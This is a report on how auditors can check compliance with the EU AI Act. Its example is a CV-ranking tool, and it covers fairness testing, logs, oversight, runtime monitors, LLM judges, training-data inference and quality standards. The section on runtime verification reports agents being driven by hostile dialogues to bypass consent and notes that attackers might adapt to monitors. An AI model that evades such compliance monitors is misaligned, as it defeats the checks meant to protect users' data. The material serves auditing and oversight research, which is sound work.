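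Chugg and colleagues offer a test that remains valid however often the auditor looks and whenever they stop. They describe it as a game in which a sceptic bets that the system is unfair. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and at each step sees one decision from each group, Y⁰ and Y¹, where 1 means shortlisted and 0 means rejected. Wealth K then changes as follows:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Yₜ⁰ − Yₜ¹))

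The sceptic chooses the stake λ before seeing the decisions, using only earlier results. With a stake of 0.5, the sceptic's wealth grows by half if the tool shortlists the man and rejects the woman, and halves in the opposite case. If the tool treats both the same way, the wealth stays the same.

When the selection rates are equal, no betting strategy makes money on average. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that wealth *ever* reaches 1/α to at most α. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor therefore declares the system unfair once wealth reaches 20, and can check as often as they like. When the rates differ, the algorithm learns which way to bet and wealth tends to grow exponentially. For a true gap Δ, the expected waiting time is at most of the order of:

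(1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α))

For a gap of 5 points and α = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,600 pairs of applicants, but this is only a rough estimate because the formula omits a constant factor. The method still requires data, but it lets the auditor stop early when a gap is large, without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

The test can also allow a tolerance, and the waiting time then depends on how far the gap exceeds it. If the auditor tolerates 3 points and the true gap is 5, the same formula gives about 27,000 pairs. A legal limit close to the actual gap would be very hard to enforce statistically.

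Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated permutation tests, a common type of significance test, on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the permutation tests were occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. With a correction, they were usually slower than the betting test. In another experiment on the census data, the model was fair for 400 steps and then became unfair. The betting test kept its guarantee on false alarms, while the corrected permutation test sometimes exceeded its permitted rate.

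The betting test cannot establish that a system is fair, because low wealth may only mean that the auditor has too little data. It may also miss a short-lived gap.

### Logs and notices

Many of these measurements depend on the system's automatic logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to log events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A ranking tool's log might therefore contain the final shortlist but not the scores or the version of the tool, in which case an auditor could calculate the gap between groups but couldn't investigate its cause.

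To test logging, an auditor can submit 50 applications, override a few rankings and count how many of these events appear in the log. This shows that logging works during the test. To find out whether it worked last March, the auditor has to compare the log with another record, such as the rejection emails that the employer sent that month.

Deployers and providers must keep logs for at least six months, which is short compared with the time the measurements take. If the employer in the example kept logs only that long, it would have data on about 200 people per group, which gives a margin of error of almost 9 points on the gap in selection rates. It would also delete the rankings before anyone knew how the new employees performed. Providers must keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, a copy of the legal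 text. For a recruitment tool, this arguably means longer than six months, but the Act doesn't specify what period is appropriate.

Firms may not even be able to show that they keep the required logs. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that these cover the relevant AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the records. Researchers have similar trouble. Yorke ran 17 configurations, but the raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and the labels and scores survived for only eight.

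Notices are easier to check. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, and must notify affected workers and their representatives about workplace systems. An auditor can apply for a job under a test identity and see whether a notice appears. If it doesn't, the employer is at fault, but not necessarily the provider. A notice that appears today doesn't prove that last year's applicants saw one, so the auditor also needs dated copies of the application form and emails. The auditor would have to ask applicants whether they understood the notice.

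### Human oversight in practice

An auditor can test the override and stop functions in a few minutes. But oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, and an override function does not protect job applicants if recruiters accept every ranking the system produces.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing oversight. In a checklist audit, an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that the overseers have received training and a warning about automation bias. This is cheap, but it may lead the auditor to assume that oversight works. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice errors, intervene when necessary and correct bad decisions. This requires expertise in psychology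 or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result.

For the ranking tool, an auditor could mix 40 deliberately wrong rankings into a recruiter's work, using a copy of the system so that no real applicant is harmed. If the recruiter catches 12, the detection rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The auditor should also count how many correct rankings the recruiter overrides, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Recruiters who know about the test may also be more careful than usual.

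Logs from ordinary work can help show whether people are overseeing the system. If recruiters overrode nothing in a year, either the tool was very good or nobody was checking it. But if a recruiter approved 300 rankings in ten minutes, one every two seconds, the auditor can be fairly sure that the recruiter wasn't really reviewing them. IAPP adds that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight, and recommends evidence such as a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

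Oversight also depends on which cases reach a person. Yorke simulated a rule that sends an output to human review when the model's confidence score is below 0.99. The rule selected from 0.9% to 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration. Some of this difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, since a score taken before the model finished its reasoning may not reflect its final answer. Still, a provider could truthfully state that people review all uncertain cases even if they see fewer than 1% of outputs.

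AI agents often act too fast for anyone to review each step. Paul and Nandy's framework therefore requires advance approval only for irreversible actions. It has people review reversible actions of moderate risk afterwards and, for the rest, check a sample large enough to detect a chosen rate of deviation. As with selection rates, smaller problems take larger samples to detect.

### Checking each step against a formal rule

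Some obligations concern the order of events, and software can check these directly. In runtime verification, a monitor receives a trace, meaning a record of everything a system does, and compares each new event with a formal rule. Suppose the employer's policy is that no rejection goes out until a recruiter has approved it. For events e₁, e₂ and so on, and any applicant a, the rule is:

eᵢ = Reject(a) ⇒ there is some j < i with eⱼ = Approve(a)

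Before the tool sends a rejection, the monitor searches the earlier events for an approval and blocks the message if there is none. Unlike a statistical test, the monitor checks every case rather than a sample. But it only establishes that the recruiter clicked "approve", not that they read the CV.

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, apply this method to four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Their monitor blocks an agent's action if it:

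- uses personal data without prior consent, where the purpose requires consent
- serves a purpose that the company hasn't declared
- involves more data than the purpose needs
- discloses a person's data after that person has requested erasure.

In one example, a customer tells a shopping agent that they agreed yesterday to receive marketing. The monitor checks for a consent event from the company's own consent system, finds none, and blocks the marketing email. Filters that examine one message at a time usually miss such violations because the email itself looks harmless.

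Kahani and colleagues tested the monitor on four agents, for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts, with 400 hostile dialogues each. All four agents used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers set it up to carry out requests without refusing, so that the results would reflect only the monitor. No violation got past the monitor and it raised no false alarms, whereas attempts to bypass consent succeeded in up to 100% of dialogues without it.

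That perfect result assumes that every event is correctly labelled with the kinds of data it contains, which are hard to determine from ordinary language. When Kahani and colleagues randomly removed 10% of these labels, the monitor missed up to 12% of violations, and when they removed 50%, it missed up to 60%. When they instead added wrong labels at a 10% noise rate, it raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless dialogues. The monitor may perform worse in practice, because real classifiers make systematic errors rather than random ones and attackers can adapt to a monitor, which the attackers in this study did not do.

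The formal rules are also only one interpretation of the law. Kahani and colleagues gave a separate language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge a sample of the violations. Its judgments matched their classification in 88% of cases overall but only 71% of those about consent. They attribute the lower figure to real ambiguity about when consent is necessary.

Outsiders can also run a version of the rules on a stored trace, which may be the most useful feature for an auditor. This version gave the same verdicts as the live monitor on all 720 test traces. An auditor could therefore recheck a company's past compliance with such rules if the company kept a complete, correctly labelled trace.

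### Language models as compliance judges

Many requirements are too vague to check with a formal rule. For instance, whether a system explains its limitations clearly depends on the meaning of what it writes. Human experts can judge this but can't read millions of outputs, so some developers use language models instead.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents GOVLLM, an open-source framework in which language models score a system's answers against legal criteria while the system is in use. To test the judges' reliability, Dussert wrote a checklist of four yes-or-no questions for each of five criteria: transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation, and resistance to malicious instructions. Four small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, then applied the checklists to 49 example answers.

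The models agreed with the reference answers on between 51.5% and 71.9% of questions. Guessing would give about 50%, so the worst model did barely better than chance, although its explanations were usually consistent with its verdicts. Some models also tended to answer "compliant" by default, or described a violation correctly and then marked the answer as compliant. Changing only the order of the questions lowered agreement on a single criterion by up to 25 points.

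Dussert got better results from a panel of models, assigning each criterion to the model that had judged it best. Averaged over three question orders, the panel reached 72.6%, compared with 69.1% for the best single model. But Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the panel and measure its performance, which favours the panel, so its advantage on new cases could be smaller or zero.

The test set has other weaknesses. Dussert alone wrote the questions and labelled the answers, without checking them against other experts' judgement. With about ten cases per criterion, the margins of error are around 15 points, or closer to 30 if one allows for the four questions about each case being related. Dussert also did not test today's largest models, so the results are only weak evidence about them.

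GOVLLM sends an output to a person when the judges disagree strongly, on the theory that disagreement indicates a legal grey area. This is sensible but will miss errors that the judges share. On 191 of the 1,199 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. Those configurations used the same model, so judges from different developers may do better, but their agreement would still not prove that they are right.

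A judge with this accuracy also raises mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs break a rule, and the judge is right 73% of the time on both compliant and non-compliant outputs. It will flag about 29% of all outputs, and only one in eight of those will be a real violation. Human reviewers would have to read every flagged output to find the real violations, and they would still miss the 27% of violations that the judge had passed as compliant.

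## Why do data quality and risk assessment have to be checked from design-time evidence?

An auditor could measure everything the ranking tool does and still not know where its training CVs came from or which risks its provider considered before selling it. Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data, and Article 9 covers the risks. Both articles mostly regulate the provider's work during development, and very different work can produce the same tool.

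### The duties on data

The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, applies to training data (from which the model learns), validation data (which developers use to choose between versions) and testing data (which they keep for the final check). The provider must manage all three appropriately, including how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of the collection.

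Suppose two providers train the ranking tool on the same 10,000 CVs, with the same code and the same random numbers. One obtained the CVs from employers who had told applicants about this use. The other copied them without permission from a job site whose users only wanted to find work. The resulting models are identical, so examining them can't show which provider acted lawfully, but a contract with the employers could.

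The provider must also manage labelling and cleaning, and state its assumptions about what the data measure. The ranking tool's labels record whom employers hired, so the provider assumes that being hired shows suitability. Recital 67 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, includes labels in the requirement that data be as free of errors as possible, and warns that historical data can contain biases. If the tool underrates nurses, an auditor can't tell from its scores whether someone mislabelled their files, recruiters were prejudiced against them, or the data contained too few of them.

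Some errors leave no visible trace at all. Suppose a software fault reverses each label with probability q, whoever the applicant is. If employers hired a share p of a certain type of applicant, the data will show:

p′ = q + (1 − 2q)p

With q = 10%, a true share of 80% becomes 74%, and a true share of 30% becomes 34%. If q is below one half, p′ rises with p, so a tool with enough data will rank the applicants in the same order as it would if every label were right.

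Article 10 also requires an assessment of whether the provider has enough suitable data. Imagine that one provider has 10,000 CVs and knows it. Another has the same CVs, but its software has copied the whole file by accident, so it counts 20,000 applicants and concludes that this is plenty. Training usually minimises the average error ℓ over the n records, and copying every record doesn't change an average:

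(1/2n) × Σ 2ℓ(xᵢ) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(xᵢ)

Both providers can therefore end up with the same fitted model, though only one of them assessed its data correctly. The same can happen with a neural network, which is trained by going through the data repeatedly, because one pass through the doubled file, with the copies end to end, is the same as two passes through the original. But if both providers make the same number of passes, the network trained on the doubled file processes each CV twice as often and may memorise more. Copying only some of the records would also change the model.

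The duties to examine the data for bias and to identify gaps are about what the provider did. A provider that examines its data thoroughly and finds nothing to correct can end up with the same data and the same tool as a competitor that never looked.

Representativeness is different because it is a property of the data. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and must reflect the place and setting of that use. Errors in use can be strong evidence against a provider's claim that its data are representative. If the provider says its data represent applicants of all ages, but the tool does no better than chance on applicants over 55, the claim is hard to believe.

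The provider may still be able to explain the errors. If 2% of applicants hold a foreign nursing diploma, a proportional sample of 10,000 contains only 200 of them, which may be too few to learn from, though the provider should then have identified this as a gap. The employer may also have caused the errors by uploading badly scanned CVs. Under Article 26(4), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers are responsible for the relevance and representativeness of input data that they control. Equal performance across groups is even weaker evidence of data quality, because a tool trained almost entirely on men's CVs may work well for women if the same qualifications predict success for both.

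An auditor therefore needs records, such as the datasheets that the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires. Buscemi and colleagues would verify the data's origin by checking whether the provider logs each transformation and tracks the versions of each data set.

### Inferring training data from a model

Models retain some information about their training data, and researchers have developed several ways to extract it. They use membership inference to test whether a model was trained on a particular record, dataset inference to test the same for a collection of records, and property inference to try to estimate a feature of the whole training set.

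Membership inference relies on models' tendency to fit their training data better than other data. A language model, for example, usually assigns a higher probability to a text it has trained on. The auditor calculates a score from such probabilities and declares the record a member of the training set if the score passes a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers should judge these tests by how many members they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because average accuracy doesn't show whether a test can identify any member with confidence. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard, and the paper's own test was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates.

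The best recent evidence on language models comes from an experiment by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. The institute's original run, which used otherwise identical data, showed how the model would have turned out without the insertions.

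With this perfect comparison, a document that the model had seen once scored higher than an unseen one in about 77% of pairs. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31.4%. No real auditor would have the perfect comparison, and tests that used only the trained model were barely better than guessing.

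Suppose a provider has used 100 of 1,000 suspect documents. With a detection rate of 3.8%, the test would flag about four of those 100, and also nine of the 900 that the provider never used. About 70% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

Collections of documents are much easier to detect than individual ones. Banaei and colleagues found that 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a set of documents, at a false-positive rate of 5%. An auditor who retrained the model with the data in a different order would need 14 pairs, and one who had only the published version from before this training stage would need 87. The test began to catch most individual documents once the training data contained somewhere between four and eight copies of each. Later fine-tuning reduced the average effect by only about a tenth. These results all come from one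 small model.

It is hard to find the other half of each pair, a comparable document that the model certainly hasn't seen. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that data owners rarely keep such documents back, and that even slight differences between the two sets produce false positives. It proposes generating the comparison texts artificially, but these may also differ from real ones. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) compares the suspect model with models that certainly weren't trained on the collection, but the method works less well if the provider used less than half of it. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) reports high detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, using only text outputs. Its method requires fine-tuning the model and measuring how much its answers change, so an auditor would need more than ordinary user access.

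Property inference would be the most useful of these methods for checking representativeness. An auditor could train many models on data with different shares of women, look for systematic differences between the models, and use them to estimate the share in the provider's data. But suppose the provider had CVs from 2,000 women and 8,000 men, and gave each woman's CV four times the weight to balance them. Training would then produce the same model as if the data contained four copies of each woman's CV, so the auditor might estimate a share near 50%, although only 20% of the people in the data were women.

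### Why a positive result falls short of proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, go further and argue that no membership test on ordinary data can prove that a large commercial model trained on it. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test rarely accuses the innocent. For a record x, a model f, a test score T and a range S of scores that count as positive, the false-positive rate is:

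FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x]

The probability is over models trained without x. To estimate it, outsiders would have to train such models, but they don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford to retrain a large model.

Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each. News articles from after the model's training period are certainly unseen, but the model may treat them differently because they mention new events. Unpublished drafts of the same article seem better, but publishing one version changes what other people write, and the model may train on that. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version, because it had trained on reviews and fan pages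 that use the published name.

Near-copies cause the same problem on a large scale. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on news articles, many of which exist in several slightly different versions. They set a membership test to a 1% false-positive rate using articles with no other versions. When the training data contained another version of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly identified the article as training data 99.7% of the time. Removing the closest duplicates and retraining didn't solve the problem. In image classifiers, which are more like the ranking tool than language models are, near-copies largely replaced the trace of the original, so even a test designed to allow for them could hardly tell whether the original had been in the training data.

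People send almost the same CV to many employers. A positive membership inference result may therefore show that the tool was trained on some version of an applicant's CV, but not that it was trained on the version from the job site. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) anticipates a court case in which an auditor presents a positive test and the accused company discredits it by showing how often the test also flags similar records that the company never used.

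Newer methods have improved on these error rates. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian et al., 2025) offers a guarantee on the expected share of accusations that are false, and *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports catching over 25% more members at low false-positive rates. But a statistical guarantee depends on assumptions about how unused records score, and an outsider can't check these for a commercial model. An authority could avoid this problem by obtaining the ranking tool's code and data and retraining it without the disputed CV, which takes little compute for a small model, but an authority that had the data could search it for the CV instead.

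Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof that a model was trained on particular data. The first is a random code that the data's owner hides in them before anyone collects them. If the owner draws the code from 1,000 possibilities and the model later ranks it among the ten most likely, the false-positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%, provided the code had no influence on other texts. Watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the wording, work similarly. The third proof is that the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, but a ranking tool can't do this because it outputs only scores. Codes and watermarks have to be added before training, so they are themselves design-time evidence.

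A negative result also proves little. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, warns that such a result doesn't establish that an example was absent from training, and *AudioTrace* (2026) treats its scores for audio models as statistical evidence only. These methods can still give an authority good reason to demand the provider's files. But even a perfect test would show only which data the provider used, not how the provider obtained them or whether anyone examined them for bias.

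### Risk analysis and hindsight

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider should remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains and inform deployers. It must also consider whether the system could harm minors or other vulnerable groups.

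Suppose one provider realises that career breaks could lower parents' scores, so it removes employment dates from its tool's input. Another provider removes them because its software can't read dates reliably. The tools are identical and neither penalises parents, but only the first provider analysed the risk.

The auditor also needs to know when the provider set the test thresholds, because the provider has a duty to set them in advance. If the tool agrees with experienced recruiters in 87% of cases, it passes a threshold of 85%, but the provider has not met this duty if it chose 85% after seeing the result. Annex IV requires dated and signed test reports, which help if the dates are genuine.

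An accident might seem to show that the provider's analysis was poor. However, Article 9 only requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, so careful providers will have accidents as well. Suppose careful analysis reduces serious errors from 4 to 1 per 100,000 decisions, and each provider's system makes 10,000 decisions. Among 1,000 careful and 1,000 careless providers, the expected numbers are:

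| | At least one serious error | No serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Careful providers | 95 | 905 |
| Careless providers | 330 | 670 |

About 22% of the providers with a serious error were careful, and 43% of those with a clean record were careless. With these numbers, an auditor can infer more from a serious error than from a clean record, but cannot be sure from either whether a provider was careful.

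Reviewers who know about an accident also tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which is known as hindsight bias. After a newspaper reports that the tool rejected every applicant with a foreign diploma, that risk looks like an obvious omission from the risk file. The legal question is whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the risk before release. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

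One way to limit the bias is to give the original risk file to several experts who haven't heard about the accident, along with the research and complaints available at the time, and ask which risks are missing. If most of them name foreign diplomas, the provider has little excuse for the omission. This only works if the file has been kept in its original form. The exercise is also worth doing for systems with a clean record, because a thin analysis can look adequate when nothing has gone wrong.

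Some risks may have been impossible for anyone to foresee. Paul and Nandy point out that large models can acquire abilities that smaller ones gave no reason to expect, so a provider can't list the resulting risks before training. This is a fair defence for some failures of generative systems, but not a general excuse. For example, it has been foreseeable for years that a tool trained on past hiring decisions might repeat past discrimination.

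Article 9 also applies after release, however, because the provider must evaluate risks that emerge from post-market monitoring. If employers complained in March that the tool misreads foreign diplomas, an auditor in June can ask what the provider did about it. The auditor can therefore inspect part of the provider's work while it is under way. But a good response in June doesn't show that the provider analysed risks before release, and an auditor who comes two years later will depend on the record of the June review, just as they depend on the original risk file.

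### Training data the provider never saw

Many providers no longer train their own models. Suppose a firm builds the ranking tool on another company's general-purpose language model, adds its own instructions and fine-tunes the model on 5,000 CVs. The firm can document the CVs, but it has never seen the vast amount of text the other company used to train the original model.

Paul and Nandy argue that a firm building on a general-purpose model doesn't have to document the model's training data. Article 53 requires the model's developer to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and on their reading the firm can rely on this summary and document only the data it controls. This is sensible, since the firm can't describe data it has never had, but Article 10 contains no explicit exception. A firm that did no training of its own might also argue that the data requirements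 cover only its testing data, as they do for systems developed without training techniques.

Paul and Nandy's compliance software checks that the summary exists and is machine-readable, but not whether it is true. A summary of billions of pages also gives little information about, for example, how the texts portray older job applicants. Marino and Lane call it an "open problem" to verify facts about such data without direct access.

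The law gives providers some help in getting evidence from their suppliers. Under the amending regulation set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amendment also covers companies that become providers by adapting someone else's system to a high-risk use, such as an employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The chatbot's provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this provision to the evidence.

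The firm can partly make up for what is missing by testing how the finished tool treats different groups. Its own testing data must meet the requirements of Article 10. It should avoid CVs that were already online when the model's developer collected its data, because the model may have memorised them, which would inflate the results. Recent applications that have never been public are safer. Good results would support the claim that the tool works, but the origin of the underlying data would remain just as unclear.

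### Collections that change every day

Other systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of documents for each request and passes the relevant ones to a language model. Paul and Nandy regard such a collection as effectively part of the training data because it shapes the answers in much the same way. Article 10 mentions only training, validation and testing data, so it is unclear whether the duties on data quality apply to the collection.

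In one example, a company assesses a chatbot that advises on creditworthiness, then rebuilds the chatbot's document collection three weeks later. The share of answers containing invented facts rises from 4% to 9%, although the model hasn't changed. An auditor who arrives afterwards can measure the 9% but can't find the cause without knowing what the collection contained before.

The ranking tool might similarly compare applicants with profiles of successful employees. If the employer adds 40 profiles on Tuesday and the tool rejects someone on Wednesday, an auditor needs the collection as it stood on Wednesday to understand the rejection. Paul and Nandy's framework therefore records a digital fingerprint of each version of the collection, keeps the search model at a fixed version, and logs the documents used for each request. A fingerprint can confirm that an old copy is genuine but can't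 recreate it, so someone also has to keep the copies. For such a system, evidence about the data has to be created every day, often by the employer rather than the provider.

### Reading the evidence years later

An auditor does not have to be present during development. If the provider releases the ranking tool in 2028, an authority can read the technical documentation at any time until 2038.

If the training data have also been kept, the authority may even learn things the provider never knew. It can count how many applicants were over 55, search for duplicates, or have experts check a sample of labels. If the experts find 20 errors among 400 labels, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 2 percentage points. Representativeness, errors and completeness are properties of the data, so anyone who has the data can check them later.

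To verify that the provider examined the data for bias in 2028, or considered career breaks as a risk, an authority needs evidence of what people did at the time. It can repeat the bias examination in 2035 if the necessary data still exist, which is doubtful for sensitive data that the provider had to delete. But neither a repeat examination nor a report that the provider writes from memory in 2035 shows that the provider did the work in 2028. The evidence has to be created when the provider does the work, even if nobody examines it until years later.

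## Which obligations concern the organisation and not the AI system?

Some obligations do not depend on how the AI system works. If the provider replaced the ranking tool with a program that puts applicants in random order, the provider would still need written procedures, an archive and trained staff. An inspector can check most of these obligations without using the product.

| Obligation | What the provider must do | How an inspector can check it |
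|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Have written policies and procedures for development, testing, data, risks, monitoring and staff responsibilities | Read the procedures, interview staff, sample records |
| Keeping documents (Article 18) | Keep the technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body for ten years | Ask for documents from several different years |
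| Contact details (Article 16) | Put its name and address on the system, its packaging or the accompanying documents | Look for the address and write to it |
| Registration (Article 49) | Enter itself and most Annex III systems in the EU database | Search the database |
| Authorised representative (Article 22) | If based outside the EU, appoint a representative inside it | Read the written mandate and contact the representative |
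| Incident reporting (Article 73) | Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them | Follow past complaints through the company |
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Attend to the knowledge and training of people who work with its AI systems | Read training records and question staff |

The authorised representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the declaration of conformity and the technical documentation and has carried out the right conformity assessment. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and inform the market surveillance authority.

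Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how documents remain available to its authorities if a provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up. A small firm that sells a ranking tool in 2028 may well be gone by 2038, so these rules could determine whether an inspector can still find its documents.

Unlike the other duties, the AI literacy duty also applies to deployers and isn't limited to high-risk systems, so an employer that uses the ranking tool has to think about its recruiters' training. According to European Parliament Research, the chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 February 2025. The July 2026 amendment reworded the duty, so an inspector has to judge training against the wording in force when it took place.

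### Procedures and the products they apply to

Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system. Some concern only the company, such as a framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, or procedures for communicating with authorities. Others concern how the company designs, tests and validates its AI systems, and must leave records for each product.

Suppose the provider's procedure requires two engineers to sign a bias report before every release. An inspector can find out today whether this procedure exists and whether the engineers know about it. The inspector needs the report itself to find out whether two engineers signed it before the ranking tool's release in March 2028. The provider might have followed the procedure for four products and skipped it for the fifth because a customer was in a hurry. The question of whether the procedure exists is system-independent,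 while the question of whether the engineers signed the report concerns a design-time obligation.

Incident reporting is also only partly independent of the system. A company can have a good reporting procedure in advance, but it must send a report only when a serious incident occurs. Registration also depends on the system, since a provider must register each one separately.

The Act adjusts the quality management duty to the provider's size, but even a small provider must be rigorous enough for its systems to comply. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The exceptions are Article 17's requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

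### How to inspect a company

An inspector usually starts with the documents. If the quality manual has no procedure for reporting serious incidents, the inspector can find that gap without testing the software. But even if the manual is complete, a consultant may have written it and the provider may never have used it.

Interviewing staff can help an inspector find out whether they use the written procedure. The inspector could ask three employees what they would do if an employer complained that the tool rejects everyone with a foreign diploma. If they give three different answers, the procedure probably has little influence on their work. The inspector could also submit an invented complaint and measure how long it takes to reach the person who decides whether to notify the authority.

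The third method is to sample records. Suppose the provider made 200 changes to its products last year, each of which required a signed test report, and ten of the reports are missing. If an inspector picks 20 changes at random, the chance of choosing none of those ten is:

(190 choose 20)/(200 choose 20) ≈ 0.34

The inspector would miss the problem about a third of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of 51. The inspector must also choose the sample, because a provider that chooses it can leave out the ten changes. A random sample from the whole company may contain nothing about the ranking tool, so an inspector interested in that tool should sample its records separately.

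Inspectors can do all this at any time, including before a product exists and after its withdrawal. However, interviews in 2031 mainly show how the company works that year. It may have hired a competent quality manager only in 2030, two years after releasing the ranking tool.

Even a thorough inspection of the provider reveals little about whether a particular system is safe or fair. Suppose the provider sells two tools, one that treats men and women equally and one that discriminates. Both tools share the same manual, archive and trained staff, so findings about the company alone can't help an employer tell them apart. Records of the work on each tool might help, but an inspector who examines them is checking design-time obligations.

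### The first harmonised standard

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the Act, as requirements and guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations in any sector that provide AI systems.

Sources give different dates for the standard because it went through two steps. The standards organisations adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and announced its publication that month. It has given providers a presumption of conformity only since 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

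This presumption reportedly covers only Article 17(1), which lists the 13 elements, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. It does not cover the next sentences, which set the documentation's minimum contents and require it to demonstrate compliance. On this reading, an authority must presume that the provider has met its duty to produce a current file, but not that the file contains enough evidence.

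The same limit applies to risk management. A quality management system must include the risk management system described in Article 9, so EN 18286 has to cover it. But the presumption doesn't extend to Article 9 itself. A provider of the ranking tool could follow EN 18286 in full and still have to prove that it identified the risk to applicants with career breaks and reduced it to an acceptable level.

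### Existing management standards

Many companies already have a certified management system. ISO 9001 is the general international standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. The Commission has cited neither under the AI Act, so following either standard doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity.

They also leave out much of what Article 17 requires. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared them with six of its elements:

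| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 offers | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation for each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes, with controls the company can select |
| Data management | Nothing | Controls the company can select |
| Post-market monitoring | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
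| Serious incident reporting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing |

BSI sells standards and certification, so it has an interest in telling companies they need another standard. But the gaps are real, since an international standard can hardly contain the reporting procedures of one EU law. BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement. A certified company can presumably keep its document control, internal audits and training records, and add the missing procedures.

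Companies can select their controls under ISO/IEC 42001, so two certified companies may have chosen different controls on data, each with a justification that satisfied its auditor. To find out what a certificate covers, a reader has to ask for the list of selected controls and ask which part of the company the auditor examined.

The standards also differ in whom they are meant to protect. BSI explains that the ISO 9000 family defines quality by how well something fulfils requirements, including those of customers. The ranking tool's customer is the employer, who may be satisfied with a tool that fills vacancies quickly even if it rejects every applicant over 55. The AI Act is largely concerned with people like those applicants, who are affected by the tool but aren't its customers.

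### Do certified management systems improve results?

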